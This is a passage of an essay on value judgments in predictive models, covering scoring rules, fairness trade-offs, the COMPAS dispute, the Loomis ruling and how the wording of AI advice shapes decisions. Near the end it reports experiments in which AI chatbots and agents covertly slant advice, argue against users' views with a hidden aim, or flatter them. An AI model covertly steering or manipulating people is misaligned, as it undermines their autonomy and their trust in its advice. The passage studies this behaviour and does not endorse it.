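Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, using a language model to identify the metrics each paper reported. At ICML, a leading machine learning conference, 55.8 percent of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. At FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability, 61.3 percent did. At CHIL, a conference on health, 78.8 percent reported AUC and 33.6 percent reported accuracy. Fewer than 15 percent of papers reported a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss. The language model may have misread some papers, but a modest error rate would not explain differences this large.

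Developers often train a model on log loss and then choose among finished models by accuracy. These two measures weight errors differently, and developers often don't state either set of weights.

Flores and colleagues propose bounded scores, which average the cost-weighted error only over a plausible range of thresholds. For a range from *a* to *b*, the calculation treats any prediction below *a* as *a* and any above *b* as *b*, so errors that could not change a decision at any threshold in that range do not affect the score.

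Researchers compared four models that predict breast cancer, which can help decide who should consider the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended risk thresholds for the drug range from 1.66 to 3 percent, and the researchers adjusted one model during training to focus on a threshold of 2 percent. That model had the worst Brier score, which covers all thresholds, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But it had the best bounded Brier score, about 18 percent lower than theirs, when only thresholds between 1.66 and 3 percent were counted. A clinic choosing by the ordinary Brier score would therefore have rejected the model that performed best at the thresholds relevant to its patients.

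As with a decision curve, someone has to choose the range. For ADNEX, the range of 5 to 40 percent came from discussions with clinicians in several countries. That range is wide, but a patient can at least see it and object. A narrow range can also become outdated if guidelines change. Developers who had chosen a heart-risk model for its performance around 7.5 percent would have had to check it again when the statin threshold fell to 5 percent.

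### If every strictly proper loss has the same optimum

Defenders of neutral predictors can reasonably reply that every strictly proper loss has the same optimum, the true probability. Switching from the Brier score to log loss therefore does not change what a perfect model would predict, whereas changing the label from cost to illness does. The weights a loss gives to different errors affect only how we rank imperfect models, so developers could avoid the dispute by building a better model.

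This is correct, but its practical importance depends on how close real models come to the true probabilities. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, identifies conditions under which all suitable losses rank two forecasts the same way. Both models must have the correct form, neither may contain errors from limited data, and one forecaster must have all the information that the other has. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. Patton concludes that such dependence is "the norm, not the exception" in many realistic settings.

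The condition about form fails whenever a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. Suppose that an abnormal blood test raises a patient's risk from 1 percent to 50 percent, but the model must add exactly 40 percentage points for it because that figure suits patients on other wards. Training can then adjust only the predicted risk for a normal result. With equal numbers of normal and abnormal results and unlimited data, training on the Brier score gives predictions of 5.5 and 45.5 percent, while training on log loss gives about 1.5 and 41.5 percent. A doctor who treats patients above 3 percent risk would needlessly treat everyone with a normal result if she used the Brier-trained model, but not if she used the model trained on log loss. A doctor who treats patients above 43 percent risk would correctly treat those with an abnormal result only if she used the Brier-trained model.

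Even a model with the right form can estimate risk poorly when data are limited. If the true risk in a group is 1 percent and a hospital has records for 100 such patients, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them deteriorated. A model fitted to those records might put the risk near zero, an error that barely affects the Brier score but can greatly increase log loss. Cases of rare outcomes accumulate slowly as a database grows. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a million records contain about 100 cases.

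Competing models also tend to use different information. One might use nurses' notes and another laboratory results. Even if both were perfectly calibrated, each could lead to better decisions than the other at some thresholds. Patton compared forecasts of US inflation from the Federal Reserve's staff, professional forecasters and ordinary consumers. The Federal Reserve did best and consumers worst by squared error, but the order changed under losses that penalized errors in one direction more heavily.

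The reply is stronger for flexible models with plenty of data. Buja and colleagues expect tailoring the loss to a threshold to help simple models most, because flexible ones are less likely to be systematically wrong. Newer methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which covers large models for data in tables, notes that different strictly proper scores can still give different fits and rankings when samples are finite or the type of model is restricted.

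Sometimes developers can show that the choice of score makes no difference to a comparison. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a Murphy diagram, which plots each model's cost-weighted error at every threshold. If one model's curve is lower throughout, that model is better by every proper score and for every cost ratio. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's solar flare forecasts have a lower curve throughout than the Korean agency's, so choosing between those two doesn't require deciding which errors matter more. Choosing between the Korean and Dublin systems does, because the Brier score and log loss rank them differently, which means their curves must cross.

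## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

Log loss, AUC and similar metrics average a model's errors over everyone, so they can't show whether one group bears more of the errors than another. Analysts check this by calculating separate measures for each group. Fairness seems to require that several of these measures be equal across groups, but no imperfect predictor can equalize them all when the groups have different base rates.

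### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. An analyst could compare groups on three measures:

- the predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who reoffend
- the false positive rate, which is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway
- the miss rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag

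A judge considering a flagged defendant needs to know the flag's predictive value. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, and a possible victim has more reason to care about the miss rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the three measures to the base rate. In a group of *N* people with base rate *b*, *bN* people reoffend. If the miss rate is *m*, the tool flags *b*(1 − *m*)*N* of them. If the predictive value is *v*, there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false flags for each correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − *b*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

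*f* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same predictive value *v* and miss rate *m* but different base rates, their false positive rates *f* must differ. The table shows an example with two groups of 1,000 people, each with a predictive value of 70 percent and a miss rate of 30 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
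| Reoffenders missed | 150 | 60 |
| Other people flagged | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Equalizing the false positive rates would create a different inequality. If the tool flagged 30 percent of the non-reoffenders in group B and still missed 30 percent of the reoffenders, only 37 percent of its flags in that group would be correct. If it cut the false positive rate in group A to 7.5 percent and kept the predictive value at 70 percent, it would miss 82.5 percent of that group's reoffenders.

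### The same conflict for scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about probabilities. It concerns three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome should also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictor is perfect.

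If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *b*. Let *x* be the average score of people in the group who have the outcome and *y* the average score of those who do not. Then *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y* = *b*, so *y* = (1 − *x*) × *b*/(1 − *b*). Two groups with different base rates can have the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

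Better prediction reduces the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) measures how far a score departs from the three conditions. For any score that is calibrated overall, the weighted sum of these departures equals the Brier score multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is spread across groups. In the example above, group A supplies 71 percent of the reoffenders and 38 percent of the others, a difference of 0.33. A Brier score of 0.20 would give a total of 0.066, and halving the Brier score would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. Departures in opposite directions cancel, so a small total does not guarantee that each departure is small.

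### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known case of this conflict is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

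| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, and that the errors ProPublica had counted were of "no practical use to a practitioner" because a judge doesn't know in advance who will reoffend. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal published by the federal courts, also concluded that the investigation had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica reviewed the company's claims and stood by its findings.

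Each side had measured a different criterion and was largely right about it. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both groups, with similar predictive values at cutoffs of 4 or higher, but that its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cutoffs. Most of the gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in base rates. If White defendants had had the same predictive value and miss rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate under the identity would have been about 27 percent, compared with 45 percent for Black defendants.

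ProPublica's data also contained a processing error, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, according to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). The predictive values in the table are therefore too high. The false positive and miss rates depend little on the share of reoffenders in the data, so they barely change after correction, and ProPublica's main finding still holds.

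### What the Loomis court decided

Less than two months after ProPublica published its investigation, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) whether judges in the state could consider COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the COMPAS score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

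Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score reflected group data rather than his own case, and that it took gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, even though he could not see how the program weighed them.

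The court reasoned that a tool ignoring the difference between men and women would misclassify both, which is in effect an argument for calibration within groups. ProPublica had found such misclassification in Broward County, which did not use Northpointe's separate test for women. Among people rated high risk there, 47.5 percent of women and 61.2 percent of men reoffended within two years.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a score must carry written warnings, including one that some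 studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

These limits are hard to separate in practice, since a judge who finds supervision unsafe will often choose prison. Loomis's judge had mentioned the score when ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

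The court did not decide which fairness criterion a risk score should meet. It described ProPublica's findings and noted that Northpointe disputed them, but said it could not evaluate the research. Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that courts usually apply to claims of discrimination.

### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

If fairness requires both calibration and equal false positive rates, almost every predictive system is unfair. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that fairness requires calibration but not equal false positive rates. On this view, a fair procedure uses the decision threshold to give proper weight to the harm an error would do to each person. If a score of 8 means an 80 percent risk for White defendants but a 60 percent risk for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone who scores 8 or higher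 unknowingly applies a lower risk threshold to Black defendants.

To show that false positive rates are different, Long imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course. In both sections, 80 percent of the papers that get a B deserve one, and the other 20 percent deserve an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
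| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, gets a B for a paper that deserves an A. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to be wronged in his section as in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If being in the other section would have made no difference to him, he can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section.

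Long also objects that equal rates would require the teacher to grade section 2 more leniently or section 1 more harshly, only because of how many good papers each contains. If a charity gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, equalizing false positive rates would mean setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money than under a single threshold. Long accepts that different thresholds can be fair if detention does more harm to one group, but that reason does not depend on base rates.

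People who defend equal error rates argue that like cases deserve like treatment. Elzayn and Goldin describe this as horizontal equity, meaning that if two people will both stay out of trouble, their group should not affect their scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to detention, where a false positive is someone detained who would not have offended, and treats equal false positive rates as the kind of fairness that matters for due process. Long answers that a court doesn't know which people would not offend. If it did, it could give each of them the same chance of release. Because it has only probabilities, it can equalize the rates only by releasing some people in one group while detaining people in the other who are no more dangerous.

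A better reply is that Filbert's case differs from a defendant's. Moving Filbert to another section would not change his paper. But a Black defendant who would not reoffend might have had fewer past arrests, and so a lower score, if he had been White and behaved the same way. Unlike Filbert, he has a reason to prefer being in the other group. Calibration may not reveal this problem, because the same policing can affect both his record and the new arrests used to test the score.

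Long could respond that this is a complaint about policing. Long already accepts that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of deeper unfairness, and that each needless detention may do more harm in a community that has many of them, which would justify a higher threshold there. Long's argument therefore shows that unequal rates do not prove unfairness. It gives less support to the claim that equality of false positive rates is a "distraction", because an unexplained gap is a good reason to investigate the records behind the scores.

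### Metrics and the values behind them

The impossibility results are about metrics, and they do not show that the values behind those metrics conflict just as unavoidably. Fazelpour warns against this kind of inference when discussing the supposed conflicts of accuracy with fairness and with interpretability, but his warning also applies to calibration and error rates. Before choosing which value to sacrifice, we should ask whether each metric measures what we care about, how people and institutions will use the model, and how its effects will develop over time.

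The earlier example of two districts shows why. People in both reoffend equally often, but scores calibrated to arrest are twice as high on average in the district where police catch more of the offenders. Adjusting the scores for the difference in policing would make them better calibrated to offending, but they would no longer be calibrated to arrest. Because the true reoffending rates are equal, the fairness criteria would then no longer have to conflict.

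Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their behavior to the decision rule and shows that a designer can then achieve both equal predictive values and equal error rates. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect rule can do this only by making the base rates equal. The result is mathematical, and real defendants may not respond as the model requires. A court could also try to change a base rate directly, for instance by helping people attend their hearings.

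Fazelpour notes that closer inspection often reveals new conflicts, and he does not claim that it removes every existing one. If the labels are accurate and the base rates really differ, a court still has to decide which inequality to accept.

### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics think choosing among fairness criteria is the wrong place to start. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to the general practice of using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not if it uses a fixed test-score cutoff or software that imitates past admissions officers.

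They call this practice predictive optimization and give seven grounds for objecting to it:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring will not help.
- The label may differ from the outcome that matters, as arrests differ from crimes.
- The people being scored may differ from those in the training data. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data behind the tool, so courts detain too many people.
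- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple model using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the software does not remove the causes.
- People need a real way to contest decisions, but providing one uses up much of the time and money that the software was supposed to save.
- People change their behavior to suit the score. Planners rejected one proposed score for allocating kidneys partly because it would have discouraged patients from protecting their own kidney function.

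Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is presumptively illegitimate. Developers win public acceptance by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the seven problems undermine all three promises. Developers and the agencies that use their tools should therefore have to justify each tool before deployment, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterward. The case for this requirement is strongest when a public body imposes a serious burden on people who cannot go elsewhere, as in pretrial detention, and weak when a travel agency chooses who receives its advertisements.

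"Against Predictive Optimization" tests its argument on eight widely used or highly consequential tools, and finds at least partial evidence of every problem in every tool. For Velogica, which estimates life insurance risk, the evidence for all seven problems is partial or circumstantial. The paper attributes such gaps partly to companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but secrecy does not show that a problem exists. Eight tools chosen for their importance also can't show that all other tools have the same faults. But a presumption only requires enough evidence to justify asking developers for answers, and the paper provides that.

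Defenders of these tools can reply that human decisions have many of the same faults. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any risk scores, including judges' own estimates, so judges who estimated risks themselves would face the same conflict between criteria. Judges must also act on uncertain predictions, and they cannot observe what the people they detain would have done if released. In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court welcomed additional information partly because so many decisions had depended on "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice".

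Wang and colleagues grant that human judgment is inconsistent, costly, biased and often arbitrary. But they argue that people can deliberate about bias and values as they decide, whereas software applies one fixed idea of fairness everywhere. Their concern about scale is persuasive, since one developer's bad choice of label can affect patients or defendants across the country, but the claim about deliberation is weaker without evidence that busy judges do much of it. They also acknowledge that software can make discrimination easier to see. ProPublica could compare thousands of defendants because each had a recorded COMPAS score.

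Human judgment has faults too, so a tool's flaws alone do not justify replacing it with unaided judgment. The presumption still holds, however, because developers have to show that their tool improves on the realistic alternatives, which include more than a judge's intuition. Wang and colleagues point out that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning on many tasks. For scarce places, such as those at a college, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They doubt that a lottery would suit bail, where equal treatment matters more, but a defendant could check the arithmetic of a simple formula and challenge the points it assigns.

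## How the output is worded and presented

A court that used a simple points formula instead of COMPAS would still have to decide what to show the judge. The report on a defendant could give a 30 percent chance of a new arrest, the words "high risk", or advice to detain him. The formula and the defendant's record would be the same in each case, but the judge might decide differently.

### Framing

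Framing changes how an estimate is presented without changing the estimate. A doctor can tell a man with a 3 percent ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke that a statin would cut that risk by about 35 percent, or that it would spare about one in 100 people like him a heart attack or stroke over those ten years. Both statements are based on the trials behind the US statin guideline, but the first probably makes the drug sound more worthwhile.

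Choosing between the two statements requires a value judgment, because doctors who accept the same trial results could reasonably disagree about whether to encourage a hesitant patient. The doctor could give him both, but she would still have to put one first.

### Number, band, flag or recommendation

Predictive systems usually present an estimate in one of four forms. The table shows each form for an invented ward patient with a 20 percent risk of deteriorating.

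| Form | What the nurse sees | What the developers add to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "20 percent risk of intensive care or death within two days" | A description of the outcome and the period |
| Risk band | "Medium risk" | Cutoffs between bands, and a word for each band |
| Flag | An alert, or no alert | A threshold for deserving attention |
| Recommendation | "Check vital signs every four hours" | An action, and a judgment that it is worth its cost |

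Only the numeric risk lets the nurse apply her own threshold. If the medium band runs from 10 to 30 percent, she sees the same label for patients at 11 and 29 percent, but a different one for a patient at 31 percent. A recommendation to check a patient more often adds both a value judgment and the factual claim that the checks would lower the risk of deterioration, which a high risk alone does not show. A CHARTwatch alert combines three of these forms. It is a flag that contains the words "high risk" and links to a protocol.

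Clinicians disagree about whether the output should be worded as a recommendation. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), one clinician asked of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Others worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation stored in the patient's record. A doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) was uncomfortable with a system recommending any action. Participants in that study thought intensive care staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this".

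### Instructions and descriptions

Wording can affect how much harm a biased predictor does. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Black or White, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

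Some participants decided without AI. The rest got advice from a language model, either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was worded either as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or as a description, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

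The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that participants would call the police. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. At a ratio of 1.54, a clinician who called the police for 30 percent of White men would call them for about 40 percent of Black men in the same situation.

| | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black men compared with White men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
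| Clinicians: Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: Black men compared with White men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased instructions differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain. The evidence that instructions caused more racial bias than flags is imprecise, because the plausible ranges for the two overlap. The evidence on how closely people followed the advice is stronger. When the biased model instructed clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so rose by a factor of 2.82, which would raise a 30 percent chance to about 55 percent. For non-experts, the factor was 3.82. Flags from the same model had no detectable effect on either group.

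Good advice also had less effect when it was presented as flags. With the unbiased model, instructions multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while flags multiplied them by only 1.57 and had no clear effect on non-experts. A hospital that replaces instructions with flags may therefore gain protection from a bad model but lose some of the benefit of a good one.

This was nearly a pure test of framing. Participants knew they should call the police if they expected violence, so a flag for violence implied the same action as an instruction to call them. The formats were less closely matched when the model detected no risk, because the instruction groups read advice to send medical help while the flag groups saw no flag. The summaries also stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants more wary of their own prejudices.

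A more recent experiment found that recommendations can work better than less direct advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five specialists had rated every available treatment beforehand. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for those who saw a list of options to avoid. Physicians without AI made an optimal choice 47.1 percent of the time, which did not differ reliably from the result for either format.

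The recommendations were often poor, and following all of them would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians did better partly by adjusting weak recommendations, for instance by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the drugs that support blood pressure. They had at least 14 treatments to choose from in each case. People handling the crisis calls could choose only between police and medical help, so they could not follow advice in part. The sepsis formats also differed in information as well as wording. The two experiments do not support a general rule that descriptions are safer than instructions. A hospital would need to test the wording on decisions its own staff make.

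### When one text contains both prediction and advice

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can mix estimates and advice in one paragraph. It might tell a patient that a side effect is rare, the benefit is modest and the treatment is worth trying. "Rare" and "modest" are categories without stated cutoffs, and "worth trying" depends on a threshold that the patient never sees.

AI advice can change what people do even if they remain as uncertain as before. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their spending, but left their uncertainty about inflation largely unchanged.

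Yu and colleagues show how easily the advice can change while the facts stay the same. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the case of the short 14-year-old boy whose family is considering growth hormone, and asked it to answer as his doctor, as the insurance company and as his parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended treatment when prompted as a specialist in children's hormones, but gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusing it when prompted as an insurer.

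This is one example, and a model told to speak for an insurer can be expected to argue like one. But a company can put such an instruction into its software where neither the doctor nor the family will see it. A model with no assigned role also has a default position, which depends partly on the people who helped train it. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, an earlier model.

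Giving a model the right values may also be harder than giving it a role. Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's coauthors, decided which patient should come first in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients. Three language models agreed with him less often on the difficult pairs. When he gave the models examples of his decisions, GPT-4 agreed with him more, but Anthropic's Claude agreed less. Kohane was the only judge, so disagreement with him was not necessarily a mistake.

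The wording of a question can change an AI's analysis and conclusion as well as the framing of its answer. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave AI agents (models that carry out multistep tasks) identical data with different descriptions of their subject. Agents were most likely to reach an affirmative conclusion when the description fitted the model's prior beliefs.

### The default values of medical models

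*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured how four language models respond to patients' stated preferences. It used two short case descriptions drawn from the notes of staff serving patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

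Each case came in 13 versions. One stated no preference, and each of the others added a sentence expressing one, such as a wish for quality of life over length of life. With four models, that made 104 trials. Each model recommended a course of action and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a stated preference | Changes in the expected direction |
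|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 63% |

Whenever a patient stated a preference, the model's output recorded it as acknowledged, yet the ratings changed by only about half a point to one point on average. Basu describes this as 3 to 7 percent of the largest possible change, but the paper's index implies 13 to 27 percent. A doctor who read that the model had taken a patient's wishes into account could not assume that the recommendation had changed much.

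A small change is not always a failure. A patient who wants to make her own decisions has not asked for more or less treatment, and a model that starts at 2.0 can move down by only one point. Changes in the wrong direction, or no change where Basu expected one, are more worrying. The last column covers only the eight preferences with a clear expected direction.

The differences between the models' defaults are also uncertain because each default is the average of only two answers. GPT-5.2's 3.5, for example, averages a 4 for the heart patient and a 3 for the cancer patient. The models also scored their own recommendations, so two models could recommend the same treatment and score it differently. Basu calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 cases and clinicians as judges.

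Basu also tested six variations of the prompt on GPT-5.2, using the heart case. Asking the model to score each treatment against several criteria raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50 to 62.5 percent, a gain of one preference out of eight. Asking it to disclose its own default values had the same effect. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average change.

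### Labels for values

Kohane also led a 2026 proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, which would describe a medical tool's priorities to doctors and patients, much as a nutrition label lists what is in food. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* gives saving money, patient autonomy and aggressive treatment as examples of such priorities. In an example from the label proposal, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A tool tuned for a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while an insurer's tool recommends waiting. Both answers are medically defensible, so checking the tools for errors would not reveal the difference in priorities.

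To fill in the labels, researchers would need answers from patients, clinicians, insurers and others to a large set of cases in which values conflict. They could then report which group's answers are most similar to a tool's. Many of these cases would have no agreed answer. In one, a young woman with anorexia refuses food supplements, and 47 percent of clinicians favor respecting her refusal while 53 percent favor preventing imminent harm.

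GPT-5.2's different scores for the heart and cancer patients suggest that a tool would need a separate label for each area of medicine. Testers would have to examine the product that a hospital or insurer actually uses, including its hidden instructions, because the growth hormone case shows that these can reverse the advice. They would also have to repeat the tests when developers update a model, and write new cases once the old ones had entered the training data. Basu reports that those who made the proposal knew of no organization with the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. Whoever did the testing would also make value judgments, including when choosing which conflicts to test.

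Readers might ignore the labels. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on people discussing British policy issues with a persuasive chatbot. A simple label had little effect, but telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence on all 60 issues. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots were already known to be persuasive, so disclosure may matter less elsewhere. The result suggests that a label on a medical tool saying "this tool's instructions favor lower spending" would probably help a patient more than a general statement that AI has values.

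### How far hidden slant moves people

Hidden values matter less if people resist slant that they do not notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

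This is good evidence that occasional hidden arguments do little to change political opinions people already hold. It is much weaker evidence that slanted medical advice has little effect. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, but a patient who asks whether to have an operation is already discussing the decision and may have no settled view.

Hidden slant had much larger effects when people sought help with a specific task. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis work with an AI agent on a policy recommendation. Without the specialists' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor at each of four analytical decisions. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When asked afterward to justify their choices,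 only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The sample was small, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave some of their 233 participants an AI adviser with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. In emotional scenarios, such as resolving a conflict, these participants shifted toward a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for those with a neutral adviser. At least three-quarters of those with a manipulative adviser still called it helpful. The choices were hypothetical and the manipulation was deliberate, so the figures may overstate the effect of a model's ordinary defaults.

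Slanted wording can also matter less than the information that comes with it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered them and favored arguments for what they already leaned toward, yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Making the AI more flattering weakened this effect. People can therefore benefit from slanted advice that tells them something they had not considered, though unslanted advice might help them more.

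### Is any wording neutral?

Developers could try to avoid these problems by showing only the probability, with no threshold or recommended action. This helps a doctor who knows what risk the patient would accept, but the developers would still have to decide how to describe the risk. They could describe the same estimate as a 20 percent chance of needing intensive care or an 80 percent chance of not needing it. They would also have to decide which comparison to show, if any, because 20 percent looks high next to the ward's average of 5 percent but low next to another patient's risk of 60 percent.

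Numbers can also imply a recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes a display that gave clinicians a risk score for whichever treatment they selected and highlighted any significant difference from the alternatives. When one treatment had a clearly lower risk, clinicians could infer that it was recommended, although the display never told them what to do. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on responsibility for AI-assisted choices, argues more generally that systems that only describe a situation can still favor goals the decision-maker does not share.

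Showing raw probabilities solves only part of the problem, because it lets the doctor choose the threshold but doesn't change the label or the loss function. A doctor who asks whether "medium risk" means yes or no may also find "20 percent" no easier to use.

Every display influences its reader, so a realistic standard of neutrality is that people should make about the same decisions whichever accurate wording they see. A hospital can test this by randomly assigning staff to see different versions, as Adam and colleagues did. If the decisions differ, someone has to choose a version and give reasons for the choice.

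By default, most clinical tools should probably state the outcome, the period, and the chances that the outcome will and will not happen. Any recommendation should appear separately, with the threshold that produced it, so that a doctor who rejects the threshold can still use the estimate. A language model could use the same layout, but its developers should also change the patient's stated preferences in test cases and check that the recommendation changes with them.

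## Proposals for advanced AI that only predicts

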